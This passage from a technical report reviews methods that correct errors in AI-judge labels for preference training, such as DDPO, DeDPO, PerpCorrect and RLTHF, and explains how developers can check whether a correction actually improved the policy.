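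The judge can also memorise the verified comparisons. Pham and colleagues prove that the judge's errors have only a small effect on the final model, but their proof requires a judge that was not trained on the data used for the correction. A judge trained on the verified comparisons will agree with their human labels, so the difference h − g will be close to zero and the correction will nearly vanish, while the judge's errors on other comparisons remain. A developer who tunes the judge or its instructions should use separate labels.

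### Damping the correction

Zhu and colleagues found that minimising the corrected loss directly could make training unstable. They phased the correction in, multiplying it by a factor that rose from near zero in the first pass over the data to one in the last. This keeps early training stable, but the judge's bias still affects training until the factor reaches one.

The tuning weight λ from PPI++ also works for training, where it reduces the noise without adding bias:

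loss = (human-label average) + λ · (AI-label average in the pool − AI-label average in the verified set)

The bracket is zero on average, so the loss is unbiased for any fixed λ. DDPO sets λ to 1. Zhu and colleagues' loss, which DeDPO also uses, sets λ to the fraction of comparisons that are unchecked, as *ABC-Align* (2026) points out. In the running example, that fraction is 0.994, so DDPO and DeDPO are nearly identical.

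Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, derived the weight that minimises a bound on the gradient's variance:

λ = n/(n + m) · σ² / (σ² + σ_e²)

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient under human labels, and σ_e² is the variance of the difference between the human-label and AI-label gradients. With label variances in place of these gradient variances, λ is about 0.55 in the running example, close to the 0.59 from the PPI++ formula.

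Neither variance is known in advance, and both change during training. Shoham and colleagues therefore adjust λ after every batch in whichever direction would have made the combined gradient smaller. They prove that this works nearly as well as knowing the best λ from the start. In simulations with 20 human-labelled and 1,000 AI-labelled examples, adjusting λ did about as well as using the best fixed value.

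With few human labels, estimating λ can itself make the result less precise. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows this for estimating an average with normally distributed labels. If the judge's labels are unrelated to people's, estimating λ always gives a less precise result than using the human labels alone, because chance correlations push λ away from zero. If they are related, the AI labels help only above a minimum number of human labels. Damping with λ also doesn't remove the danger of memorisation, because the loss on each of the judge's mistakes still falls without limit, only λ times as fast.

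### How DDPO performed

Xia and colleagues took datasets of human preferences, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI judge, and restored the true label on 20% of the comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to summarise forum posts and to answer single questions. They compared DDPO with DPO on the mixed labels and with DPO on entirely clean labels. They used GPT-4o-mini to measure how often the policy's answers beat the dataset's reference answers.

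Another dialogue test replaced the random flips with labels from an AI judge, Qwen3-1.7B. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B stood in for human labelers, and the two models agreed on 62.43% of comparisons. The table shows win rates at a temperature of 0.1, where the policy nearly always writes its most likely answer.

| Test | Before preference training | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all labels clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
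| Summaries, 40% random flips | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% random flips | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO closed about 90% of the gap between mixed and clean labels when the errors were random flips, and 60% when a real model was the judge. The second figure is more relevant because random flips are the easiest kind of error, and a flip-rate correction could have handled them too. At a temperature of 1.0, DDPO's summaries beat those of the policy trained on clean labels, 63.9% to 62.1%. Better labels can't explain this lead, so differences of a couple of points in these tests probably mean little.

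The tables omit the most important comparison, a policy trained on the human labels alone. The disagreement rates of 40% and 38% are well above the 25% at which full residual correction stops helping. If preferences are evenly split, 40% of labels are flipped at random, and there are four unchecked comparisons for each verified one, the DDPO gradient has nearly twice the variance of the gradient from the human labels alone. The best λ would then be about 0.16, while DDPO uses 1. Variance isn't all that matters in training a network, and seeing more prompts may itself help, but discarding the AI labels might have worked just as well. DDPO may have beaten the mixture mostly because it gives the human labels far more weight.

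People played a limited part in these tests. In the dialogue test with a real judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B both supplied the "human" labels and scored the results, so the test shows that DDPO can move a policy from a small model's preferences towards those of a larger one. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reference labels in a further test on film reviews, where DDPO raised the win rate from 83.9% to 93.3%. A verified share of 20% is also far larger than the 0.6% in the running example.

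### DIPO and DIPO+

DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which may not describe real preferences well. Identity preference optimization (IPO) does not use this model. It directly maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to one from the reference model, minus the usual penalty. Xia and colleagues correct this probability in their second method, debiased IPO (DIPO).

At each step, the policy writes one new answer to each prompt and the reference model writes two. The judge compares the new answer with each of the two, and the average result estimates the win probability. DIPO then subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias, the average difference between the judge's labels and the human labels in the verified set. Density ratios adjust this average to reflect the answers that the current policy would write.

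In theory, DIPO is the more robust of the two methods. Its error depends on the judge's error multiplied by the error in the density ratios, so it stays small if either is small. But the proof assumes that the ratios stay within fixed limits. In practice, Xia and colleagues clip the ratios, which become less reliable as the policy moves away from the model that wrote the verified answers. For the dialogue test, Xia and colleagues limited answers to 32 tokens to save computing time, which also kept the ratios from growing very large.

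DIPO gained less over its baseline than DDPO did. In summarisation with 40% random flips, the win rate was 66.2% for IPO on mixed labels, 71.7% for DIPO and 85.3% for IPO on clean labels. An offline version of IPO with no correction reached 73.1%. In a test where Qwen3-30B-A3B was the judge and gpt-oss-20b stood in for people, the two agreed 78% of the time, and DIPO scored 79.0% compared with 77.6% for IPO on mixed labels.

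DIPO+ adds a second estimate of the win probability that uses only the human labels, which raised the two results to 77.6% and 82.4%. The larger share of human labels probably explains part of the gain, which again suggests that a policy trained on them alone would have been a strong baseline. Adding the second estimate also doubles the reward relative to the penalty unless the developer adjusts β, so the policy may simply have moved further from its starting point.

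The "human" labels in these tests came from models. In DIPO's summarisation and dialogue tests with random flips, Qwen3-1.7B represented people and Qwen3-30B-A3B was the weak judge. The DDPO dialogue test reversed these roles. The results support the claim that the correction can move a policy from one set of preferences towards another, but they provide little evidence of how well it handles the differences between a current AI judge and people.

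### DeDPO against human labels alone

Pham and colleagues ran the missing comparison, though with images. They took 5,000 pairs of generated images with human preferences, kept the human labels for 1,250 pairs, and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, label the other 3,750. On a held-out sample, the model's labels matched the human ones in about 80% of cases. They trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. The table shows PickScore, an automatic score from a model trained on human image preferences.

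| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

DeDPO beat training on the human labels alone by 0.15 and 0.26 points and matched a model trained on four times as many human labels. Its scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 across 15 test runs with different random seeds, so random variation between those runs doesn't explain the improvement. Scores could vary more across different draws of 1,250 human labels.

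The judge's errors were at least partly systematic. When a prompt asked for a painting in a certain style, Qwen2.5-VL favoured images that kept to the style, while people often preferred realistic-looking images that ignored it. When Pham and colleagues replaced Qwen's labels with human ones and flipped 20% of them at random, DeDPO's score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 21.91 to 21.72, slightly below the result for human labels alone.

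But the result with Qwen's labels is better than the information in those labels can explain. If 20% of the AI labels are wrong and people are evenly split, 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels carry about as much information as 1,500 human labels, not 5,000. Another test used labels from CLIP, an older image model that agreed with people only about half the time, so its labels were close to random. On SDXL, DeDPO with these labels scored 22.57, the same as the human labels alone, as the theory predicts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scored 21.90, almost as high as with Qwen's labels. The generator can't have learned what people like from CLIP's labels, so at least some of the gain must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the larger updates on verified pairs or from the extra images.

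The gains were also smaller on a second dataset, HPDv2, where DeDPO beat training on the human labels alone by 0.05 points with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.07 with SDXL. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, 5,000 human labels did no better than 1,250, so there was little lost performance for any correction to recover.

Automatic scores also reflect the judge model's preferences. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared images for 200 prompts and chose DeDPO's in about 57% of cases and those of the SDXL model trained on 5,000 human labels in 27 to 31%. A method that tries to imitate human labels shouldn't clearly beat the real ones. Gemini may have chosen DeDPO's images more often because it shares some of Qwen's preferences, and a panel of people could have settled the question.

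### Smaller verified sets

One experiment by Pham and colleagues comes closer to the running example. They kept about 1,200 human labels and increased the AI labels from 3,800 to 98,800, which lowered the verified share to 1.2% and raised the multiplier to about 83. DeDPO's PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed between 21.89 and 21.96, while DPO on the mixed labels fell to 21.69. So a large multiplier doesn't have to ruin training. If they kept to their usual 1,000 steps of 128 pairs, training used each pair only about once at the largest size, which left the generator little opportunity to memorise. The 26-fold increase in AI labels brought no lasting gain. The DDPO bound would suggest this result, because the error of the correction depends on the number of human labels.

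Shoham and colleagues estimated people's ages from photographs using 700 human labels, about 4% of the total, and 16,500 labels from a model trained on few young faces. Mixing the two sets of labels gave worse results than using the human labels alone. Residual correction did better than either, even when the labelling model was weak.

The benefit can disappear when human labels are very scarce. Zhu and colleagues trained an image classifier on 100 categories with 100 images each. With five human labels per category, the corrected loss reached an accuracy of 4.9%, compared with 4.3% for mixed labels and 3.9% for human labels alone. With one human label per category, all three methods reached 2.7 to 2.8%. These accuracies are low and the task is unlike preference learning, but many developers can afford only about this many human labels, 100 to 500 in total.

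### Modelling the judge's deviation instead

Residual correction is noisy because it makes no assumption about the judge's errors. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce the noise by assuming that the judge's preference is the human reward difference plus a deviation that depends on a few features of the comparison, such as length. They model human labels as depending on the reward alone, so fitting both kinds of labels together separates the reward from the deviation. If the features miss part of the judge's bias, that part ends up in the estimated reward, whereas residual correction would still remove it on average.

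Tests of this method used Arena votes, 17 judges, 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. A reward model trained only on the new human labels predicted held-out votes with 56.8% accuracy. Adding judge labels raised this to 58.2% when the comparisons were chosen at random, and to 58.3% when they were chosen to separate reward from deviation. The choice of comparisons mattered more for a simulated policy, whose shortfall against a reference policy fitted to other human votes was 0.0183 with human labels alone, 0.0049 with random comparisons and 0.0020 with chosen ones.

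These results come from a reward model with only two features, and the small label budgets don't include 8,575 earlier comparisons that had both human and judge labels. Du and colleagues used those comparisons to learn the features of the reward and the deviation. A developer with only 600 verified comparisons would have to use them to learn both the shape and the size of the bias.

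## Relabelling individual comparisons

A developer can also keep the ordinary DPO loss and look for judge labels that are probably wrong, then reverse or drop them before training. People can't check a pool of 100,000 comparisons, so a second model, the relabeller, does most of the searching.

### When to trust a relabeller over the judge

If the judge is wrong on 22% of comparisons and the relabeller on 25%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 36% of comparisons. The judge is right in slightly more than half of these, so always using the relabeller's label would raise the flip rate from 22% to 25%. Reversing labels only helps where the relabeller is more accurate than the judge, so most methods reverse a label only when the relabeller is confident.

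Dropping labels is less demanding. If the developer drops every comparison on which the two models disagree, 64,000 of the 100,000 remain and only 8.6% of their labels are wrong. If errors are random, the full pool carries about as much information as 31,000 correct labels (100,000 × 0.56²), while the smaller pool carries about as much as 44,000. But this gain depends on the two models' mistakes being unrelated. If the relabeller also favours long answers, both models give the same wrong labels, and those labels stay in the data.

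### PerpCorrect

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, proposed an early relabeller called PerpCorrect. It uses perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. For each comparison, the method calculates

PPLDiff = log perplexity(prompt + marked answer) − log perplexity(prompt + other answer)

A model that has learned people's preferences should find their preferred answer more likely, so a high PPLDiff suggests that the label is reversed.

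Before any preference training, the PPLDiff values of correct and reversed labels look the same. Kong and colleagues therefore take a copy of the model they want to train and run DPO on the verified comparisons. This separates the values into two overlapping groups, and they fit a bell curve to each, one on each side of zero. They then take the clearest cases, reverse the labels with the highest values, and add all of these cases to the copy's training data. They repeat this for several rounds until the curves are well separated. Finally, they reverse every label whose value is above the point where the curves cross.

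They tested the method with Llama-2-7B on Golden HH, a dialogue dataset with about 12,000 training comparisons, after flipping some of the labels at random. The table shows accuracy on test comparisons.

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PerpCorrect, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| 20% | 82.6% | 90.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| 30% | 68.5% | 83.2% | 93.9% | 95.5% |
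| 40% | 53.2% | 65.6% | 90.5% | 94.9% |

With 20% of labels flipped, close to the rate in the running example, PerpCorrect beat rDPO by only one point. It also needs far more computing, because it retrains the copy and scores the whole pool in every round. But it needs few human labels. With 40% of labels flipped, its accuracy was 81% with 10 verified comparisons, 95% with 50 and 96% with 200. Golden HH seems to be an easy dataset, because several methods exceed 95% on it. On the harder OASST1 dataset, with the model phi-2 and 40% of labels flipped, PerpCorrect reached 68%, compared with 52% for DPO and 45% for rDPO.

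All of these flips were random, and the method depends on that. Reversing a label changes the sign of PPLDiff, so random flips produce a mirror image of the correct labels' curve. A real judge makes more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. If it makes most of its mistakes on close ones, the wrong labels have PPLDiff values near zero, where PerpCorrect can't separate them from correct labels.

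### A classifier on the judge's activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tried to get better labels from the judge's activations, the numbers a language model produces at each layer as it computes its output. They converted each layer's activations into the verdict the judge would give if it stopped at that layer, and averaged the results over both answer orders. A simple classifier then learned from human labels how much weight to give each layer, with no change to the judge itself. For a judge with 40 layers, the classifier has only 41 parameters, so a few hundred labels are enough to fit it.

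They compared this classifier with cheaper remedies, using 256 human labels, six judges and four benchmarks, which makes 24 judge-benchmark cells.

| Source of the label | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | 56.8% |
| Majority of five verdicts | 58.1% |
| Verdict averaged over both orders | 60.0% |
| Prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position | 61.7% |
| Classifier on activations | 68.2% |

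The whole gain came from the 12 cells on LLMBar's misleading pairs and RewardBench 2, where the classifier beat the other methods by 17 to 21 points. It did 1 to 5 points worse than them in the other 12 cells, on JudgeBench and Arena.

A rule that uses only answer length picks the correct label 80% of the time on LLMBar and 96% on RewardBench 2. The classifier did worse on both in a larger test with 50 judges, at 76% and 84%. But length doesn't explain all of the classifier's accuracy. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features, it still reached 61% on LLMBar, compared with 50% when they trained it on shuffled labels.

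They suggest using the classifier if length alone predicts at least about 75% of human labels. This would rule out using it in the running example, where people preferred the longer answer in only 60% of the large-gap comparisons. But that test measures how well length predicts people's choices, while the problem in the example is how heavily the judge relies on length. A developer can test the classifier directly by fitting it to some of the verified comparisons and checking its predictions on the rest.

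The classifier also did better than one attempt to retrain a judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-Small-24B on 3,349 human labels and fitted the classifier to the same labels. On 590 test comparisons, the original judge was right 70.0% of the time, the fine-tuned judge 65.9% and the classifier 75.3%. They didn't tune the training settings. The fine-tuned judge's accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.9% on safety comparisons but rose from 69.0% to 71.5% on the rest, where the classifier reached 78.1%.

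LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, was more accurate than the classifier. It trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. With 256 labels, accuracy averaged across four judges and three benchmarks was 55.0% for the judge's verdict, 63.4% for the classifier and 72.4% for LoRA. For a developer who can fine-tune the judge, LoRA is the better method to try first.

To test whether the new labels improve a policy, they trained small models with DPO on three versions of the same comparisons. The table shows how often each policy picked the better answer in test comparisons.

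| Benchmark | Judge | Policy size | Judge's labels | Classifier's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar | Qwen 7B | 3B | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma 9B | 1.5B | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen 7B | 3B | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

The classifier's labels did better in four of the five cells. Mukherjee and Sitaram count the last row as a tie because a second run showed no difference. A policy that had only learned to prefer shorter answers would score about 80% on LLMBar, so the large gains there may overstate the improvement. The gains of 1 to 3 points on RewardBench 2 are a more realistic guide to what a developer could expect, though length predicts the labels there too.

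The method works only with judges whose weights are available, which excludes the leading commercial models. The classifier also has to be trained on the kind of comparison it will label. One trained on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 did 29 points worse than the judge's own verdicts, so using an old verified set from a different source could make the labels worse.

### Spreading a few labels through activations

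Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, label comparisons with a linear classifier instead of an AI judge. They pass both answers from each of 500 human-labelled comparisons through the model they want to train and record its activations at the last token, in layers just past the middle. They train the classifier on these activations to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, then use it to label up to 50,000 further comparisons, marking the higher-scoring answer in each as preferred. This method could suit groups of people whose preferences AI judges predict poorly.

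The labels it produces are noisy. With Qwen3-0.6B, they matched the original labels in 58% of comparisons on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, 62% on UltraFeedback and 75% on Nectar. The larger Qwen3-14B, asked to judge the answers directly, matched 71% on UltraFeedback and 90% on Nectar, but was at chance on the helpful-harmless data. Human labellers agree with each other only about 63% of the time on that dataset, which left little room to improve on 58%. For the judge in the running example, which is right 78% of the time, labels this noisy would be useful only as a second opinion.

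Training on the spread labels worked better than training on the 500 human labels alone. Galatolo and Beloucif trained five models with DPO on the helpful-harmless data and had another language model compare the resulting policies on 500 prompts. The policy trained on spread labels won more often for four of the five models. With Qwen3-14B it won 47% to 29%, and with Llama 3.2 3B 41% to 30%. For the other three models, including the one where it lost, the difference was small enough to be chance.

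The method lost to DPO trained on all 50,000 original labels, winning 17 to 34% of comparisons and losing 61 to 67%. When DPO was given fewer original labels, the method won against 1,000 labels but lost against 2,500 for four of the five models. For the fifth, Gemma 3 4B, it lost even against 1,000. Spreading 500 labels therefore made them worth perhaps 1,000 to 2,500 original labels for the other four models, even though the method's policy trained on 50,000 comparisons.

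Label smoothing, the technique behind cDPO, reduced the gap. With Qwen3-0.6B, it cut losses against the policy trained on original labels from 63% to 40%. The researchers also recommend IPO, because policies trained with it on spread labels often matched or beat those trained on the original ones. But their other results cast doubt on this advice, since on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO policies trained on random labels beat those trained on spread labels for all five models. If random labels win, the training itself was probably going wrong, so the comparison is weak evidence of label quality.

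### RLTHF: finding doubtful labels for people to fix

A developer can also use a model to find the doubtful labels and leave the decision to people. The judge's stated confidence can be a poor guide to which labels need checking. On LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the judges' confidence predicted their mistakes worse than chance, while their classifier's confidence worked well. On Arena, the two confidence measures performed almost the same.

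Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find doubtful labels with a reward model trained on the judge's own labels. The idea is that the reward model learns the patterns in the easy comparisons, which the judge mostly gets right, and then disagrees with labels that don't fit. The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, and a reward model trains on these labels.
2. The developer calculates how far the reward model scores the marked answer above the other, and sorts the comparisons by this margin. Plotted in order, the margins fall steeply, level off and then fall steeply again. Labels before the levelling-off point are mostly right, and those after the second drop begins are often wrong.
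3. If the margin is 3 at the point where the curve levels off, the method reverses all labels with a margin below −3 without asking anyone. People check the next most doubtful labels, starting from there.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with high margins. The method leaves out many of the AI labels in the middle at first and fewer in later rounds.
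5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 for several rounds. The last reward model then relabels the whole dataset for DPO.

To save effort, people worked only on a random quarter of the data. They labelled 6% of Anthropic's helpful-harmless comparisons (about 9,700 labels) and 7% of a set of forum-post summaries (about 6,500 labels). On test data from the first dataset, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate and the reward model's were 89.6% accurate. On the second, the figures were 78.8% and 88.0%. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B with DPO and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare its answers with those from before preference training.

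| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random comparisons relabelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The figure of 6 to 7% of human effort is optimistic, because the "human" labels in this study make RLTHF look better than it would with real checkers. To remove errors from the public datasets, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, which changed 25% of the labels in the first dataset and 20% in the second. The simulated checkers' labels therefore always matched that model's predictions, and another reward model can learn such consistent labels much more easily than the choices of real people. The reversed labels did produce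 a better policy than the originals, so the reversals probably fixed more errors than they caused.

Tests that removed parts of the method measured the contribution of the human labels, starting from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini. After five rounds on the dialogue data, the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without human labels, it reached 75.7%. With human labels, it reached only 75.8% when it neither repeated them nor left out uncertain AI labels. The many AI labels outweighed the few human ones, as happens when a developer simply mixes the two.

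### Skywork-Reward-V2: a human-verified core for a very large pool

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to clean a pool of 40 million public comparisons, most of them written or labelled by language models. They kept 26 million and trained eight reward models on them.

In the first stage, people verified labels under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and language models but made the final decision themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on the verified ones. For each verified comparison that the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar comparisons from the pool. Several language models labelled these by vote, with similar human-verified comparisons in their prompts as examples. The researchers ran this cycle eight times.

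The second stage used no people. It relied on the best reward model from the first stage and a second one trained only on human-verified comparisons. A label could stay if it agreed with the second model and with either the first model or the language-model judges.

The human-verified core is far larger than a typical verified set. Liu and colleagues report that it contains under 500,000 comparisons. They also report that fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which comes to roughly 100,000 labels. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

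An experiment on an early version of the dataset compared this process with filtering the same data using only language models and a reward model. The scores are averages over several reward-model benchmarks after eight rounds.

| Training labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance, discarded labels reversed and added back | 74.5 |
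| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, discarded labels reversed and added back | 83.0 |

Reversing the discarded labels added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. Liu and colleagues found support for this result by having people judge random samples of the kept and reversed labels. With the two reward models from the first stage, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. With two older reward models, they agreed with 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the reversed ones, which is not much better than reversing labels at random.

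In tests on the first round alone, filtering by language models improved the score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people improved it by 2.3. Putting similar human-verified examples in the language models' prompts added 0.9 points. This technique is the easiest part to copy with a few hundred verified comparisons, because it needs no training.

The gain also depended on how carefully people checked each comparison. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points with the full protocol and tools. For a small verified set, spending a few minutes fact-checking each comparison may therefore help more than collecting extra labels.

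### When the relabeller shares the judge's bias

RE-PO, RLTHF and similar methods treat a label as suspicious if it doesn't fit the patterns in the other labels, so they can learn the judge's bias instead of correcting it.

In the large-gap comparisons of the running example, the judge prefers the longer answer 336 times and is wrong in 108 of them. It prefers the shorter answer 64 times and is wrong in 12. A relabeller that had learned to favour length would confirm all 336 labels and reverse all 64. This would fix 12 errors and create 52, raising the total from 120 to 160. Dropping the 64 labels instead would leave no examples in which a shorter answer wins. In either case, the cleaned data would look more consistent, and a new reward model would fit it better.

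RLTHF guards against this by having people check a small sample of the labels with which the reward model agrees most strongly. They do this before the first round, and the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. Xu and colleagues found no serious problem in their sample. In the running example, 100 such checks could reveal about 32 errors, enough to stop the process. A developer who checks only the doubtful labels would miss these errors.

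Relabelling can also make preferences look more certain than they are. If 60% of people prefer one kind of answer to another, the labels should reflect that split. A relabeller that always picks the more popular kind makes the labels unanimous, and training then exaggerates the difference in reward. The developer can avoid this by using the relabeller's probability as the label, as Lee and colleagues did with PaLM 2, though the probability has to be accurate.

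### Keeping a random sample beside targeted checks

Targeted checks find more mistakes for the same effort. If 60% of the most doubtful labels are wrong, 600 checks repair 360 of them, compared with 132 for a random sample. But the pool contains about 22,000 wrong labels, so 360 repairs lower the flip rate only from 22% to 21.6%. Any larger improvement has to come from a relabeller that learns from the repaired labels and corrects others in the pool.

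Targeted checks also overstate the pool's flip rate. Inverse-probability weights can correct this only if every comparison had a known, nonzero chance of being checked. In RLTHF, people start at one point in the sorted list and work through its neighbours, so most comparisons have no chance of being checked and weighting can't correct the overstatement.

A simple solution is to divide the budget. The developer could have people label 300 comparisons drawn at random, then spend the other 300 checks on doubtful labels. The random sample should be kept from the relabeller, because a relabeller trained on it would look more accurate than it is, as would a judge tuned on the verified set. With only 300 random comparisons, the margin of error for the flip rate would be 4.7 percentage points instead of 3.3.

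The same 300 labels can also measure the effect of relabelling, with no further human work. Suppose 66 of the judge's labels in the sample were wrong, and the relabeller fixes 30 of these but spoils 12 that were right. The flip rate falls from 22% to 16%, an improvement of 6 points, give or take 4.2. Counting both kinds of change matters because a relabeller that fixes 30 labels and spoils 30 leaves the flip rate unchanged.

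If the relabeller reverses only 5% of the pool, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 reversed labels, too few to estimate reliably what share of the reversals were right. The developer can instead sample the kept and reversed labels separately, as Liu and colleagues do, then weight each group by its share of the pool to get the overall flip rate.

The developer can also use this new rate to correct the loss for the remaining errors, although this may not help. When Kong and colleagues used rDPO instead of DPO after PerpCorrect, accuracy rose by 0.8 points with 40% of labels flipped but fell by 0.8 to 1.5 points at lower flip rates. They estimated the remaining flip rate from the overlap of their two fitted curves, not from a random sample of human labels.

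## Checking whether the correction helped

To find out whether a correction helped, the developer has to train one policy with it and others without it, then have people compare the policies' answers, because a lower flip rate in the labels doesn't guarantee a better policy.

### Keeping some human labels for the test

The developer should set aside part of the verified set before estimating any flip rate or tuning any setting. If 400 of the 600 comparisons in the running example are used for the correction, the other 200 can measure a reward model's accuracy to within about 6 percentage points. Training three times and leaving out a different 200 each time uses all 600 as test data and narrows the margin of error to about 3 points.

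These comparisons don't include the new answers that the trained policy writes. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can rule out failure after training. They construct four cases that have identical scores on the fixed set and differ only in the model that training starts from. In one, removing a bias improves the policy. In another, the policy improves but picks up a new bias. In the other two, the policy gets worse, once because a new bias replaces the old one and once because the correction goes too far. The final test therefore needs new answers from the trained policies, on prompts that none of the training runs used.

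### The training runs to compare

All runs should start from the same model.

| Training labels | What a comparison with the corrected run measures |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | Whether the AI labels add anything |
| AI labels alone | Whether the human labels add anything |
| Both, mixed | Whether the correction does more than simple mixing |
| Human labels for every comparison, where they exist | How much room for improvement remains |

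Each run needs its own tuning, because a number of training steps that suits 100,000 comparisons will make a model memorise a set of 600. The developer should try the same number of settings for each run, or the run on corrected labels may do best only because it was tuned more. The run on human labels alone is easy to forget, as the DDPO tests show.

Galatolo and Beloucif add two useful controls, the model before preference training and a model trained on random labels. Comparing against the second shows whether an improvement comes from the labels.

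Few developers can pay people to label a whole pool of comparisons. They can instead test the correction on a public dataset that already has human labels, hiding most of those labels and having their own judge label the same comparisons rather than randomly flipping the human labels.

### Repeating with different verified sets

When the verified set is small, the correction can vary a lot depending on which comparisons are in it. A different 600 comparisons could easily have given a flip rate of 19% or 25% instead of 22%. Repeating the training with new random seeds but the same 600 comparisons doesn't measure this variation.

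Suppose five draws give corrected policies that beat the mixed-label policy in 52, 55, 49, 57 and 53% of comparisons. The average is 53.2%, but with only five draws the 95% interval runs from about 49 to 57%. A developer who ran only the fourth draw would have seen 57% and reported a clear success.

Varying the size of the human-verified set, for example using 150, 300 and 600 comparisons, also helps by showing how many human labels the correction needs to beat training on those labels alone. A developer with only 600 comparisons can draw several random subsets of 300, but these overlap, so their results will vary less than results from newly collected sets of the same size.

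### Why the labelling judge can't score the result

The policy trained on uncorrected AI labels has learned the judge's preferences, including its biases, so the same judge will tend to overrate it. A successful correction moves the policy away from those preferences, so the judge can rate the corrected policy lower even though it is better.

Suppose the corrected policy always writes much shorter answers than the uncorrected one, and people prefer the shorter answers 55% of the time. If the judge has the same error rates as in the running example, it picks the shorter answer in 0.55 × 0.325 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 20%, of cases, so the corrected policy would look much worse than the uncorrected one even though people prefer it.

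Adjusting the scores for length reduces this problem. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) predicts which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been the same length, and the adjusted results correlate better with human rankings. But the adjustment can change which method wins. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a policy trained on GPT-4o's preferences scored poorly on AlpacaEval 2, probably because its answers were about 200 characters longer than those of the policy it was compared with. A developer who uses such a benchmark should report both the raw and the adjusted scores.

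The size of a judge's length bias also depends on the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on the benchmark MT-Bench, but warns against generalising from a single set of instructions. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with people 419 times. In 248 of these cases, it chose the longer answer when people preferred the concise one.

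A model closely related to the labelling judge is also a poor choice. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on data from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash and had both judges compare the results. They measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the two judges' average for that student, as a percentage of that average. When the students learned to imitate answers from the same model that judged them, the excess was 23.6%, compared with 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series and 2.8% when it was from an older series. When the students instead trained with DPO on pairs labelled by the judge, as in this report's examples, the excess was 5.2%. At a win rate near 50%, that puts the two judges about five points apart, which is enough to hide a modest improvement or show one that isn't there.

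Rescoring with an unrelated judge is an easy first check. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a model trained on rewards from Gemini 3 Flash and evaluated by the same judge. When GPT-5.4-mini scored new answers to the same 81 prompts, the trained model's lead over the original shrank to 0.023 (0.795 against 0.772). The cause of the smaller lead is unclear because both the judge and the answers had changed.

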